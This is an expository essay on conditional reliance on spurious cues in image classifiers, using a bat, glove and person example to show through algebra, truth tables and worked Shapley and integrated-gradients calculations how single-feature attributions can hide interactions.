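# Conditional reliance on a spurious cue, and what it means for explaining a model

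## A glove that counts only when a person is present

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and outputs which kinds of object the picture contains. Its makers train it on photographs that people have labelled, and the training rewards any regularity that leads to the right label. When two things usually appear together, the classifier can therefore use either one as evidence of the other, such as water for a boat or a skier for skis. Researchers call this kind of evidence a *spurious cue* because it helps prediction in the training data but is not part of the *target*, the object that the model has to recognise. *Salient ImageNet* (2021) defines spurious features as those "not essential to the true label".

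A model may use a spurious cue in some pictures and ignore it in others. Suppose a model must decide whether an image contains a baseball bat. When a person is in the picture, the model answers yes if there is a glove and no if there isn't. When there is no person, it bases its answer on the bat itself. This is *conditional reliance*, in which a model's use of one feature depends on the value of another. Here the bat is the target, the glove is the spurious cue, and the person is the *context object*, whose presence determines whether the model uses the cue.

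Kim, Plumb and Talwalkar (2022) proposed this example as a hypothetical in *Sanity Simulations for Saliency Methods*. They wrote that a model might learn to "rely on the glove only when the hitter is present" and otherwise on the bat. The networks they trained classified images of letters and boxes, not bats. In the published version, the figure that introduces the bat is labeled "Hypothetical Ground-truth Feature Attribution" and illustrates a different rule, in which the model relies on the hitter and the glove together.

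### Three kinds of reliance

Kim and colleagues use the bat to illustrate three ways a model can treat spurious features. Under *no reliance*, the model uses only the bat. Under *full reliance*, it uses only the spurious features, which are the glove and the hitter. Under *conditional reliance*, it uses both the bat and the spurious features, and their example is the rule "glove if there is a hitter, otherwise bat".

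Their wording for the last case is a little looser than their example. It also covers a model that adds up the evidence from the bat and the glove in the same way for every picture, which would not be conditional reliance. The settings they went on to build all have the stricter form, in which one object determines which of the others matters, and this is the form that causes problems for explanations. They also count the hitter as a spurious feature, along with the glove. This is reasonable, since a person is not part of a bat, but the hitter only determines whether the glove counts and is never evidence for or against a bat.

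Shortening the conditional rule to "the model detects a glove and a person" changes the rule. The easiest way to see the difference is to go through every combination of the three objects.

| In the picture | Correct answer | "Glove and person together" | "Glove if person, otherwise bat" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person, glove, bat | yes | yes | yes |
| Person, glove | no | yes | yes |
| Person, bat | yes | no | no |
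| Person only | no | no | no |
| Glove, bat | yes | no | yes |
| Bat only | yes | no | yes |
| Glove only | no | no | no |
| None of the three | no | no | no |

When a person is in the picture, both rules follow the glove and give the same answer. When there is no person, the both-cues model always answers no, because it needs both a person and a glove to answer yes. The conditional model uses the bat instead and gets all of these pictures right. Across the eight combinations of person, glove and bat, the both-cues model gets four wrong and the conditional model gets two wrong, both with a person present.

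The both-cues rule is also conditional in a sense, since the glove matters only when a person is present. Kim and colleagues still class it as full reliance because the bat plays no part in it, and their benchmark treats it and the conditional rule as separate settings. Under the conditional rule, by contrast, the target determines the prediction when the context object is missing.

So a tester whose photographs all contained people could not tell the two models apart, however many photographs she used. This could plausibly happen. COCO, the collection that much of this research uses, consists of everyday scenes, and Lin, Maire and colleagues (2014), in *Microsoft COCO*, describe how they looked for pictures with several objects in them, partly by searching for pairs such as "dog + car". They wanted context in the pictures because many objects are too small or too ambiguous to identify without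 it. As a result, some objects hardly ever appear alone. Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *[Re] Don't Judge an Object by Its Context*, counted 1,834 training photographs in which a baseball glove appears with a person and 19 in which it appears without one. They then compared a trained classifier's average predicted probability of "glove" on glove pictures with and without people. The average was about 31 times as high when people were present, the largest such ratio for any pair of categories they identified in COCO. The study they were reproducing had reported a ratio of 339, but neither figure is very reliable, because there were so few gloves without people to average over. Both figures are for recognizing gloves, and neither study lists such a ratio for bats.

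*Don't Judge an Object by Its Context* (Singh, Mahajan and colleagues, 2020), the study with the higher figure, reports that pictures of an object in its usual company often look different from pictures of the same object alone. Skateboards with riders, for example, tend to appear from similar viewpoints, while skateboards on their own appear from many. Pictures of bats might differ too, with the bat a blur when someone is swinging it but a large, plain shape in a shop catalogue. Such differences would give a network a way to treat the two groups of pictures differently. This is a reason to think a conditional rule is possible, but it doesn't show that a network uses one.

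Training can make a network follow a rule of roughly this form. Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, kept a large pretrained vision network fixed and trained only the final stage, which turns the network's internal features into a score for "English springer", a breed of dog. They added a penalty meant to make that score follow the rule "rely on the tongue when it is visible, otherwise on the ears". Heat maps of the result concentrated on the tongue when it was visible and on the ears when it was not, and the researchers report that masking parts of the input confirmed the change. Their rule differs from the bat rule in two respects. The tongue and ears both belong to the dog, so neither is spurious, and the condition is whether the tongue itself is visible, rather than whether a separate context object is present. Because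 the researchers trained the rule in deliberately, their result doesn't show how often ordinary training would produce one.

### Explaining a single answer

Someone who wants to know which rule a model follows will usually start with an *attribution*, an explanation that gives each input feature a number for its part in one prediction. If the features are pixels, the numbers can be shown as a heat map over the picture, called a *saliency map*. The terms are used loosely. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020), for example, uses "saliency methods" and "feature attribution methods" as two names for the same family, whose purpose is to give some insight into why a network made a specific decision. Because the decision is specific, a saliency map for the bat model concerns a single picture, in which a person is either present or absent.

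Many attribution methods work by comparison. To give the glove a number, they compare the model's output on the photograph with its output on something that stands for the same photograph without the glove. That stand-in is the *baseline*. There is no neutral way to make a glove absent, so whoever computes the attribution has to choose: black pixels, a blur, a grey box over the object. For a conditional rule the choice has consequences, because a baseline that blanks out the whole picture removes the person too, and without the person the glove no longer counts. (Papers in this field also use "baseline" for the ordinary model against which they compare an improved one. The two senses have nothing to do with each other.)

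A second loose usage, "detect" for "classify", is more likely to mislead a newcomer. Under the standard distinction drawn by Lin and colleagues, a *classifier* determines only whether an object is present in an image, while a *detector* also locates it, typically with a box around the object. Much of the literature on spurious cues nevertheless uses "detect" for classifiers. Kim and colleagues write of a model trained to "detect" a baseball bat, but their conference slides caption the same example "classify: baseball bat". *Finding and Fixing Spurious Patterns with Explanations* (Plumb, Ribeiro and Talwalkar, 2021) likewise describes image classifiers that "detect" tennis rackets.

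The difference between a detector and a classifier matters for how a glove could come to stand in for a bat. A detector that confused the two would often put its box around the glove, which would reveal the error. A classifier gives one answer for the whole picture, without indicating which part produced it. Singh and colleagues note that the problem gets worse when the labels state only which categories are present, because the model then has no guidance about where each one is in the image. A saliency map does not turn a classifier into a detector, because a bright patch on the glove is meant to show what influenced the answer, not where the model has located a bat.

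### Two true descriptions that mislead

Suppose an engineer checks the bat model on a few photographs from a game. The saliency maps highlight the glove, so she notes that the model uses the glove. She then expects it to report a bat in a picture of a glove alone on a bench, and to miss a bat in a shop catalogue. The model gets both pictures right. If she tries to fix it by collecting several hundred pictures of gloves on their own, labelled "no bat", she will be adding examples that the model already classifies correctly. It will probably still report a bat when a fielder has a glove and no bat.

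A colleague checks the same model on catalogue photographs and wrongly concludes that gloves will cause no trouble anywhere. His maps highlight the bat, so he writes that the model uses the bat. That explanation fails for the fielder and for a batter at the plate with no glove in the frame, where the model outputs "no".

Neither of them had a faulty map. Each description fits the pictures it was based on but gives wrong predictions for the others, because it leaves out whether a third object, a person, is present.

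The obvious check on a context-dependent model, testing it on pictures without people, can also fail here. The tennis-racket classifier of Plumb and colleagues was right on 86.6% of racket pictures with people in them and 41.2% of those without, so it makes sense to look for that model's errors in pictures without people. The bat model makes no mistakes on such pictures, so anyone who tested it the same way would pass it.

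Real maps can be worse than the ones in this story. Plumb and colleagues show a saliency map for their racket classifier that might lead a reader to conclude that the person played no part. When they removed the person, the classifier no longer predicted a racket. When they removed the racket and left the person, it still predicted one. Kim and colleagues raise the same worry about the people who most need the maps, practitioners who rely on them to find out what kind of rule their model follows.

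Singh and colleagues illustrate the two familiar types of error with kitchen appliances. A model can miss a microwave outside its usual surroundings, or report a refrigerator that isn't there because the scene is a kitchen. Newer models still make the second type of error. In an example from *ReactBench* (2026), a test of models that answer questions about images, a model described a baseball inside a boy's empty glove. *ReactBench* attributes the error to the model identifying the activity as playing baseball and supplying the object that usually goes with it. Context misled the model, but one such answer cannot show whether the context's influence depended on something else in the picture.

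One view is that an explanation of the bat model should give each feature a single score, and that well-chosen scores can credit the glove, the person and the bat with their proper shares of the answer. Another is that pairs and groups of features also need their own scores, so that "glove together with person" gets a separate entry. The view closest to the work of Plumb and colleagues is that it is better to add objects to pictures or remove them, and record how often the model's answer changes.

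## How a conditional cue produces an interaction

The bat rule fits in one line of algebra. Let g equal 1 when a glove is in the picture and 0 when there is none, and let p and b do the same for the person and the bat. Let f stand for the model's answer, 1 for yes and 0 for no. Then

f = p·g + (1 − p)·b

With a person present, p is 1, the bat term vanishes and f equals g. With nobody in the picture, the glove term vanishes and f equals b. Two settings in the benchmark of Kim and colleagues have this form, with one box for the person, another for the glove and a letter for the bat. These are the eight possible pictures:

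| Person (p) | Glove (g) | Bat (b) | p·g | (1 − p)·b | f |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The effect of the glove is the value of f with the glove minus its value without, while everything else stays the same. With or without a bat, this effect is 1 when a person is present and 0 when nobody is. The *interaction* between glove and person is the difference between these two effects, 1 − 0 = 1.

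*Interpretation of Interaction* (Berrington de González and Cox, 2007) gives the usual statistical definition, that two factors interact if their separate effects do not combine additively. This agrees with the definition above, because in an additive model the glove would contribute the same amount to every picture and the difference would be 0. Berrington de González and Cox also warn that the word does not imply that the factors act on each other in the world. A fielder at one edge of a photograph and a glove lying on the grass at the other edge still interact in the statistical sense, because the glove's effect on the model's output depends on whether the fielder is present.

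Starting from the person gives the same interaction. Adding a person changes f by g − b, which is 1 − b when there is a glove and −b when there isn't, so the difference is again 1. Unlike the glove's effect, the person's effect changes sign. Adding a person changes the answer from no to yes in a picture of a glove alone, and from yes to no in a picture of a bat alone.

### What each term contributes

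Multiplying out the brackets gives

f = b + pg − pb

Any function of on/off inputs has exactly one expansion of this kind, as a sum of products. *Analysis of Boolean Functions* (2012) states the theorem for inputs coded −1 and 1, and it also holds for 0 and 1. In the general form, which appears in *TN-SHAP-G* (2026), every group of features has a coefficient, which is added only when all the features in the group are present. Three features make eight groups, including the empty one, and in the bat rule five of the eight coefficients are zero.

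A group's coefficient is the output for a picture containing only that group, minus the coefficients of all the smaller groups inside it. An empty picture gives 0 and a bat alone gives 1, so the bat's coefficient is +1. A glove alone and a person alone each give 0, so their coefficients are 0. A person with a glove gives 1, so the pair's coefficient is +1.

A person with a bat gives 0. The bat alone contributes 1, so the pair needs a coefficient of −1 to cancel it. A glove with a bat gives 1, which the bat's own term already accounts for. When all three are present, the existing terms add up to the right answer, 1 + 1 − 1 = 1, so no three-way term is needed.

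Game theorists call these coefficients *Harsanyi dividends*. *Can We Faithfully Represent Masked States to Compute Shapley Values* (2021) describes the dividend as the additional benefit that features produce together, beyond what they produce alone or in smaller patterns. Its example is a set of image patches that together form an animal's head. "Benefit" is an awkward word for the −1 in the bat rule, where the combination has a negative effect.

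*Does a Neural Network Really Encode Symbolic Concepts?* (2023) lists a property that connects the dividends to the difference between effects. When a feature is added to a group, the coefficient of the enlarged group equals the smaller group's coefficient with that feature present, minus its coefficient with that feature absent. The glove has an effect of 1 when a person is present and 0 otherwise, so the coefficient for glove and person is 1 − 0 = 1. The bat has an effect of 0 when a person is present and 1 otherwise, so the coefficient for bat and person is 0 − 1 = −1. The rule therefore contains two interactions of opposite sign, both involving the person. Reporting only the interaction between glove and person describes just the term pg, which on its own is the simpler rule "glove and person together".

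The coefficients of single features depend on how the inputs are coded. If capital letters stand for the same three objects, with −1 for absent instead of 0, the rule becomes

f = ½ + ¼G + ¼B + ¼PG − ¼PB

The glove now has a term of its own, although the model has not changed. When absence is coded as 0, a feature's own coefficient is its effect in an otherwise empty picture, where a glove has no effect. When absence is coded as −1, the coefficient is half the feature's average effect over all combinations of the other features, and half of those combinations include a person. *BELIEF in Dependence* (2022) attributes the difference to the products of the variables. A product of two −1/1 variables equals 1 whenever the two agree, including when both objects are absent, while a product of two 0/1 variables equals 1 only when both objects are present. So the statement "the glove has no effect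 of its own" is true of the bat model only for an otherwise empty picture. The two interaction terms appear under both codings.

### Two units are enough

A neural network can follow this rule with very little machinery. A *ReLU* unit, one of the most common building blocks, adds up its weighted inputs and outputs the total if it is positive and 0 otherwise. Two such units produce the bat rule:

f = relu(g + p − 1) + relu(b − p)

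In the glove unit, relu(g + p − 1), the total inside the relu is −1 when neither object is present, 0 when one is, and 1 when both are. The unit therefore outputs 1 only for a glove with a person, matching the table's p·g column. *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (2024) uses the same unit to compute "and" for two on/off inputs. In the bat unit, relu(b − p), the total is 1 for a bat without a person, −1 for a person without a bat, and 0 otherwise, so its output matches the (1 − p)·b column. The sum therefore agrees with f on all eight pictures.

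One unit would not be enough, because adding a person changes its total by a fixed amount. Its output could therefore only ever rise or only ever fall, while the rule requires a rise when there is only a glove and a fall when there is only a bat.

A real network receives pixels, so its earlier layers would have to detect whether each object is present. It also doesn't need a separate unit for each pair of features, which would take 499,500 units for 1,000 features. *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* proves that a network can share units between pairs, provided only a few features are present at a time. Each unit takes in a small random subset of the features, with the same −1, so it becomes active when at least two of them are present. Averaging the units that receive both features in a pair then recovers "and" for that pair, with a small error.

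*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, gives a bound on the number of units that grows with the eighth power of the logarithm of the number of features, so the network saves units only when there are very many features. The result also shows only that such a network exists, and training may not find it. Still, if an engineer finds no "glove with person" unit in a bat model, the result is a reason to be cautious about concluding that the model lacks the interaction, which could be spread over many units.

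The formula and the network give the same outputs for the eight pictures but not for inputs between them. If all three objects were half faded, with g, p and b at 0.5, the formula would give 0.5 and the network 0. Methods that use gradients, the rates at which the output changes with small changes in an input, can therefore give different results for two models whose outputs match on every ordinary picture.

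### The average depends on the photographs

Suppose an engineer wants a single number for how much the bat model relies on gloves. She removes the glove from every test photograph that contains one and averages the resulting changes in the model's output. Each change is 1 if the photograph contains a person and 0 if not, so the average is q, the share of glove photographs that contain a person. The same model would have a different average on a test set with a different share.

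Kim, Zhang and colleagues counted 820 COCO test photographs with both a glove and a person and 9 with a glove and no person, so q is about 98.9%. Their training counts give 99.0%. Following Singh and colleagues, they also built two test sets for each object and its usual context. The "co-occur" set leaves out photographs of the object without its context, and the "exclusive" set leaves out photographs of the two together. For gloves and people, q is 1 in the co-occur set and 0 in the exclusive set, so the bat model would appear to rely entirely on gloves in the co-occur set and not at all in the exclusive set.

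Conversely, removing the bat changes the answer only when nobody is in the picture, so its average effect is the share of bat photographs without people. In a collection taken at baseball games, where most photographs include people, the bat would look almost irrelevant to a bat classifier.

Epidemiology has less artificial examples of this problem. Berrington de González and Cox write that an average risk for men and women combined would be meaningless in one study of coffee and Parkinson's disease. Men who drank six or more cups a week had 0.34 times the risk of men who drank none. Among women, the figure was 1.09, with no evidence of any effect.

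That verdict is a little too strong for the bat model. A picture editor with a fixed archive might want to know how many of the model's answers would change if the gloves disappeared, and q measures this. But q does not describe the model in a way that she could apply to a different archive. The coffee and bat examples also differ in what the investigator can vary. A researcher studying coffee cannot assign people's sex, so it makes sense to ask about coffee's effect within each sex and not the other way round. A tester of the bat model can edit either the person or the glove out of a photograph, and so can study how the effect of each depends on the other.

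### Interactions that come and go with the scale

The bat rule outputs only yes or no. Most classifiers first compute a score, which can often be read as *log-odds*, the natural logarithm of the ratio of the probability of yes to the probability of no. An S-shaped curve then turns the score into a probability. Effects that add up in the score generally do not add up in the probability, and vice versa.

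*On the interpretation of removable interactions* (Wagenmakers, Krypotos and colleagues, 2011) illustrates the problem with a 100 km drive. Going from 40 to 50 km/h and from 60 to 70 km/h are equal increases in speed, but the first saves 30 minutes and the second about 14. The interaction therefore appears in travel time but not in speed.

A classifier other than the bat rule might have log-odds of −6 + 4g + 4p, which contains no product of g and p.

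| In the picture | Log-odds | Probability of "yes" |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | −6 | 0.2% |
| Glove only | −2 | 11.9% |
| Person only | −2 | 11.9% |
| Glove and person | 2 | 88.1% |

The glove adds 4 to the log-odds whether or not a person is present, so there is no interaction on that scale. In probability, it adds about 12 points without a person and 76 with one. But it multiplies the probability by about 48 without a person and by about 7 with one, so measured as a ratio, it looks more important without a person. The ratios that Singh and colleagues report can also become very large simply because the denominator is close to zero.

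*Is Shapley Explanation for a model unique?* (2021) adds a further scale, the decision itself. If this classifier outputs yes whenever the probability is above 50%, it does so only when both objects are present. Its decisions then match the "glove and person together" rule exactly, although the underlying score is a plain sum.

Medical statistics has the same difficulty. *Evaluating individualized treatment effect predictions* (2022) points out that a treatment with a constant effect in log-odds lowers some patients' risk by more percentage points than others'. *BELIEF in Dependence* makes the more general point that models of this type can impose interactions even when their formula appears to contain only separate effects, and that the reverse can also happen.

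Berrington de González and Cox give an example in which the choice of scale affected a policy. Compared with non-smokers who had no exposure to asbestos, smokers had 21.7 times the risk of lung cancer, people exposed to asbestos had 10.2 times the risk, and people with both had 43.1 times the risk. If the risks multiplied, the last figure would be about 221. If they added, it would be about 31, which was consistent with the data. So the factors interact negatively on a multiplicative scale but act independently on an additive one, and the biology did not determine which scale was right. The investigators wanted to know whether asbestos workers needed special help to stop smoking, which depends on the number of extra cases smoking causes. Since smoking added about as many cases among people exposed to asbestos as among those who weren't, the data gave no reason for a special programme.

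Anyone who examines a classifier faces a similar choice of scale. Probabilities or decisions are the natural scale for studying wrong answers, while log-odds are better suited to studying how the network combines its evidence.

### Why the bat rule's interaction remains

An interaction is *removable* if some change of scale makes the effects additive. *Evaluation of removable statistical interaction for binary traits* (Satagopan and Elston, 2012) develops methods for checking this when the outcome is yes or no, such as whether a person has a disease. *On interpretation of interactions* (Loftus, 1978) considers experiments on forgetting, where researchers measure the probability of a correct answer but want to draw conclusions about memory. Loftus assumed only that better memory means a higher probability of a correct answer. Under that assumption, many apparent interactions could disappear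 or even reverse when expressed in terms of memory. Those that survive are *crossover* interactions, in which the order of the results depends on the context. Loftus included cases where the two lines on a graph only touch, because one factor has no effect in one of the contexts.

The glove's effect is of this touching kind, and no rescaling removes it. Suppose some strictly increasing function h turned the bat rule's output f into a sum of separate contributions from glove, person and bat. The glove's contribution would then be the same in every picture. Without a person, adding a glove leaves f unchanged, and so h(f) too, which means the glove's contribution must be zero. But with a person present and no bat, adding the glove moves f from 0 to 1, and h(1) is greater than h(0), so the contribution cannot be zero and no such h exists.

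The function has to be strictly increasing so that different values stay different. Birnbaum (1982) gives an example in which a rescaling turns 5 and 6 both into 6, and 7 and 8 both into 8. An additive model fits the rescaled numbers perfectly, although no additive model could reproduce the order of the original numbers. The 50% threshold merges values in the same way, which is how an additive score could produce the same decisions as the "glove and person together" rule.

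The argument also requires an effect of exactly zero, which is hard to establish by measurement. Wagenmakers and colleagues call such interactions "borderline nonremovable" for this reason. They warn about results near the top or bottom of a scale, where small differences are hard to detect, and classifiers often give probabilities close to 0 or 1. If the log-odds were −12 + 4g + 8p, the glove would add about 0.03 percentage points without a person and 48 with one. A tester who rounded to whole percentages would record no effect without a person and a large effect with one, even though the log-odds contain no interaction. The problem is common. Of 66 significant interactions that Wagenmakers and colleagues found in one year of the journal *Psychology and Aging*, they classed only four as clearly nonremovable.

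For the bat rule, the change in sign of the person's effect is better evidence of an interaction. In any additive score, the person's contribution would have to be both positive, to explain the rise in a picture of a glove, and negative, to explain the fall in a picture of a bat. Rescaling the score or applying a threshold does not help, because neither can turn a higher score into a lower output. An additive score can therefore imitate the "glove and person together" rule but not the conditional one.

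Berrington de González and Cox describe a medical case with the same structure. One type of hormone-replacement therapy was associated with a higher risk of endometrial cancer among women of normal weight (1.54 times that of women who had never used it) and a lower risk among obese women (0.67 times). They note that such reversals are relatively rare, but caution against counting only reversals as interactions, because interactions that would disappear on another scale can still be important.

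To look for a reversal in a real bat classifier, a tester needs to compare the output with and without a person in two kinds of picture, one with a glove and no bat and one with a bat and no glove. She needs to show that adding a person reliably moves the output in opposite directions in the two kinds, but not that any effect is exactly zero. The photographs for this test are hard to find. Kim, Zhang and colleagues counted 28 pictures of a glove without a person among the more than 120,000 in the two parts of COCO that they used.

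## The case for one score per feature

Unlike the test for a reversal, an attribution needs only the photograph being explained and a baseline, which is part of its appeal. Two papers make the main case for giving each feature a single number. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, which uses a rule from game theory to divide credit among the features. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) introduced integrated gradients, a method for neural networks.

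The bat rule is small enough to work out both scores by hand, along with two simpler ones. The example is a photograph with a glove, a person and a bat, for which f = b + pg − pb equals 1. The baseline is an empty picture, for which f equals 0. The scores below are in the order glove, person, bat.

### Four scores for one photograph

A feature's *leave-one-out score* is the output for the photograph minus the output with that feature removed. Removing the glove leaves a person with a bat, and the output drops from 1 to 0, so the glove scores 1. Removing either the person or the bat leaves the output at 1, so each of them scores 0.

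The *gradient* gives the rate at which the output changes when each feature changes slightly and the others stay fixed. For the formula, these rates are p for the glove, g − b for the person and 1 − p for the bat. In this photograph g, p and b are all 1, so the gradient is also 1, 0, 0.

Both scores can be 0 for a feature that matters. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of a model with one input, 1 − relu(1 − x), whose output rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At x = 2 the gradient is 0, although x accounts for the whole difference from the baseline. Leave-one-out scores fail when either of two features is enough to produce the model's answer. If a model answered yes whenever a photograph contained a glove or a bat, removing just one of them from this photograph would not change the answer, so both would score 0.

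*Integrated gradients* handles flat stretches by following the output all the way from the baseline. It moves all the features together from their baseline values to their actual values, averages each feature's gradient along the way, and multiplies that average by the feature's total change. At a fraction t of the way, all three features equal t, so the gradient is t for the glove, t − t = 0 for the person, and 1 − t for the bat. Averaging over t from 0 to 1 gives ½ for the glove, 0 for the person, and ½ for the bat.

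The *Shapley value* brings the features in whole, one at a time, and averages each one's effect over all possible orders. Three features have six orders:

| Order of arrival | Glove | Person | Bat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glove, person, bat | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Glove, bat, person | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Person, glove, bat | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Person, bat, glove | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Bat, glove, person | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Bat, person, glove | 1 | −1 | 1 |
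| **Average** | **½** | **0** | **½** |

In the last order, the bat changes the answer to yes, the person changes it back to no, and the glove changes it to yes again.

These two methods give the bat half the credit, while the simpler ones give it none, because they compare different pictures. Leave-one-out and the gradient start from the full photograph, where a person is present and the bat doesn't affect the output. The other two cover the whole range of pictures from the empty one to the full photograph, including some where the bat does affect the output because there is little or no person.

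### Why the scores should add up

The scores from either Shapley values or integrated gradients always add up to the model's output minus its baseline output. Sundararajan and colleagues call this *completeness*, and Lundberg and Lee have a similar property called local accuracy. Completeness matters most when people use the model's numerical output directly, as with a model that sets insurance premiums. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (2022) explains that completeness lets a reader treat each score as a portion of the change in output. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) adds that it gives meaning to the size and sign of the scores.

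Completeness is one of several *axioms*, properties that the researchers require of any acceptable method. Sundararajan and colleagues chose this approach because they could not find a satisfactory experiment. When a score looked wrong, they could not tell whether the fault lay in the altered images, the model or the attribution method. Their other axioms include:

- *Sensitivity*: if the photograph and the baseline differ in one feature and have different outputs, that feature gets a nonzero score.
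- *Dummy*: a feature that never affects the output scores zero.
- *Linearity*: the scores for a weighted sum of two models are the same weighted sum of their separate scores.
- *Symmetry*: two features that play interchangeable parts, and have equal values in both the photograph and the baseline, score the same.
- *Implementation invariance*: two networks with the same output for every input get the same scores.

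Lundberg and Lee show that, among methods that explain a prediction as a sum of one number per feature, only the Shapley value has all three properties they require. The first is local accuracy. The second is that absent features score zero. The third is that a feature's score never falls when the model changes so that the feature contributes at least as much to every combination of the other features.

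*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that this uniqueness theorem holds only after someone has chosen how to define the model's output when some features are missing, and that this choice affects the scores. The corresponding claim for integrated gradients, that it is the only method of its type to preserve symmetry, was too strong. Lerma and Lucas (2021) constructed another in *Symmetry-Preserving Paths in Integrated Gradients*, though they called their counterexample artificial and saw no reason to give up the straight path that integrated gradients uses.

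Methods that give each feature one score can still take interactions into account. Lundberg and Lee use a "sickness score" that is 5 when a patient has only a fever or only a cough, 2 when she has both, and 0 when she has neither. For a patient with both, the leave-one-out scores are −3 and −3, as though each symptom made her healthier, and they add up to −6 even though her sickness score is 2. The Shapley values are 1 and 1, which divide the negative interaction equally between the symptoms and add up to her score of 2.

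Lundberg and Lee also asked people recruited online to divide the credit themselves. Thirty people considered the sickness score, and 52 considered three men who jointly won one dollar for each question their best scorer got right. The men got 5, 4 and 0 right. Shapley values divide the five dollars 3, 2, 0, whereas leave-one-out scores of 1, 0, 0 account for only one dollar. People's most common answers agreed much better with SHAP than with two rivals, LIME, which fits a simple linear model around one prediction, and DeepLIFT, which passes credit backwards through a network. This is good evidence that Shapley values match people's sense of fair shares. But the participants already knew the rule, which someone examining the bat model is trying to work out from the scores.

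Single scores have also helped researchers find faults in models. Sundararajan and colleagues trained a model to tell what kind of answer a question called for, and found that it treated the name "charles" as a sign of a yes/no question. If a name always pushes towards the same answer, one score describes that spurious cue well. In a chemistry network, several atoms in one molecule got identical scores despite having different neighbours, which the researchers traced to a flaw in the network's design.

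Sundararajan and colleagues acknowledge that their work does not explain how features interact or what rules a network follows, and Lundberg and Lee list interaction effects among the next steps.

### Why the person scores zero

The expansion of f shows the cancellation. The term b gives the bat 1. The term pg adds 1, split equally between the glove and the person, and the term −pb subtracts 1, split equally between the person and the bat. The person therefore gets ½ − ½ = 0, and the bat gets 1 − ½ = ½.

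The axioms force this result for the formula. By linearity, a method can score the three terms separately and add the results. The two features in each product are interchangeable, so symmetry gives them equal scores. The dummy axiom gives the third feature a score of zero, and completeness fixes the total. Any method that obeys these four axioms therefore gives the person a score of zero. *Aumann-SHAP* (2026) proposes a finer way to divide interactions among features, which follows the path from one input to another and includes the equal split as a special case. A finer division can help when two features contribute unequally to an interaction, but here the features in each product contribute equally.

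The zero score breaks none of the axioms. The dummy axiom requires an irrelevant feature to score zero, but it allows a relevant feature to score zero too. Sensitivity applies only when the photograph and the baseline differ in a single feature, and here they differ in three.

The person's score of zero is arithmetically correct, because the person raises the answer in one of the six orders, lowers it in another, and makes no difference in the remaining four. But an engineer who reads the scores as a list of what matters would dismiss the person as irrelevant, even though it is the one object that determines which cue the model uses.

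Lundberg and Lee define SHAP by comparing the output with its average over the data, given the features already known, rather than with the output for an empty picture. Suppose people, gloves and bats appear independently, in fractions q, r and s of all pictures. The person's score in our photograph is then (1 − q)(r − s)/2. If each object appears in half the pictures, the glove scores ⅜, the bat ⅛ and the person still 0. The person's score is not zero when gloves and bats differ in frequency, but if 99% of the pictures contain people, it cannot exceed 0.005 in size. Real gloves and people do not appear independently, so this calculation is only a guide, but it suggests that averaging over baseball photographs would still leave the person's score near zero.

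### Same answers, different scores

The two-unit network relu(g + p − 1) + relu(b − p) gives the same output as the formula on all eight pictures. Shapley values with an empty baseline depend only on those eight outputs, so they remain ½, 0, ½. Integrated gradients also depends on the half-faded inputs between the baseline and the picture, where the formula and the network differ.

The glove unit outputs 0 until the fading is half complete. From then on, its slope is 1 with respect to both the glove and the person, so each gets ½. In the bat unit, b and p are equal throughout, so the total inside the ReLU is always 0. The ReLU's graph has a corner there and no single slope, so the software has to choose one by convention. With the usual choice of 0, the bat unit contributes nothing and the scores are ½, ½, 0.

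The simpler rule "glove and person together" gets exactly these scores. An engineer who relied on them would conclude that the model ignores bats, although the same network identifies every bat correctly when nobody is in the picture. Under other conventions, a slope of 1 gives ½, −½, 1, and a slope of ½ happens to restore ½, 0, ½. Each set adds up to 1, so checking the total would not reveal the difference.

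Lerma and Lucas noticed the underlying mathematical problem. Their example is max(x, y), whose partial derivatives do not exist where x equals y. The bat unit is the same function with a term subtracted, max(b, p) − p. Lerma and Lucas repaired the proof of completeness by requiring the model to be differentiable at almost every point along the path, but here the model is not differentiable at any point on the path. *Path-Sampled Integrated Gradients* (2026) likewise assumes that the model is smooth along the path when it states the method's desirable properties.

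The problem also arises when the bat's and the person's signals are only nearly equal, which matters because a real network would rarely give them exactly equal strength. If the bat's signal is slightly weaker than the person's, the scores are close to ½, ½, 0. If it is slightly stronger, they are close to ½, −½, 1. The bat's score goes from 0 to about 1 while the output hardly changes.

Shapley values avoid this difficulty but have others. Sundararajan and colleagues note that a 100-by-100-pixel image has 10,000 features, far too many to try in every order. Integrated gradients, by comparison, usually needs 20 to 300 gradient calculations. They also suspect that mixtures of the image and the baseline, such as a scene with half its objects blacked out, could produce misleading scores because the training data contained nothing similar.

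Integrated gradients and Shapley values can disagree even when corners or odd pictures aren't the cause. For a function that returns the smaller of its two inputs, with inputs of 1 and 3 and a baseline of zeros, integrated gradients gives all the credit to the first input, while the Shapley values are ½ and ½. Sundararajan and colleagues call the choice between the two answers "somewhat subjective".

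### What one photograph leaves open

A different model, ½g + ½b, always gives half a point for a glove and half a point for a bat. Its output for our photograph is 1, and both its Shapley values and its integrated gradients are ½, 0, ½. The bat rule has the same scores, even though the person is decisive in that rule and has no effect in this model.

An engineer who knew that her model outputs only 1 or 0 could rule out the additive model, which outputs ½ for a bat alone, but she still couldn't identify her model's rule from the scores. Of the 64 possible yes/no rules for three objects that output 0 for an empty picture and 1 when all three are present, six have the Shapley values ½, 0, ½ for our photograph. One is the bat rule. Another is its mirror image, "bat if there is a person, otherwise glove", which would need the opposite repair. Two more are "glove and bat together" and "either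 a glove or a bat", neither of which involves the person.

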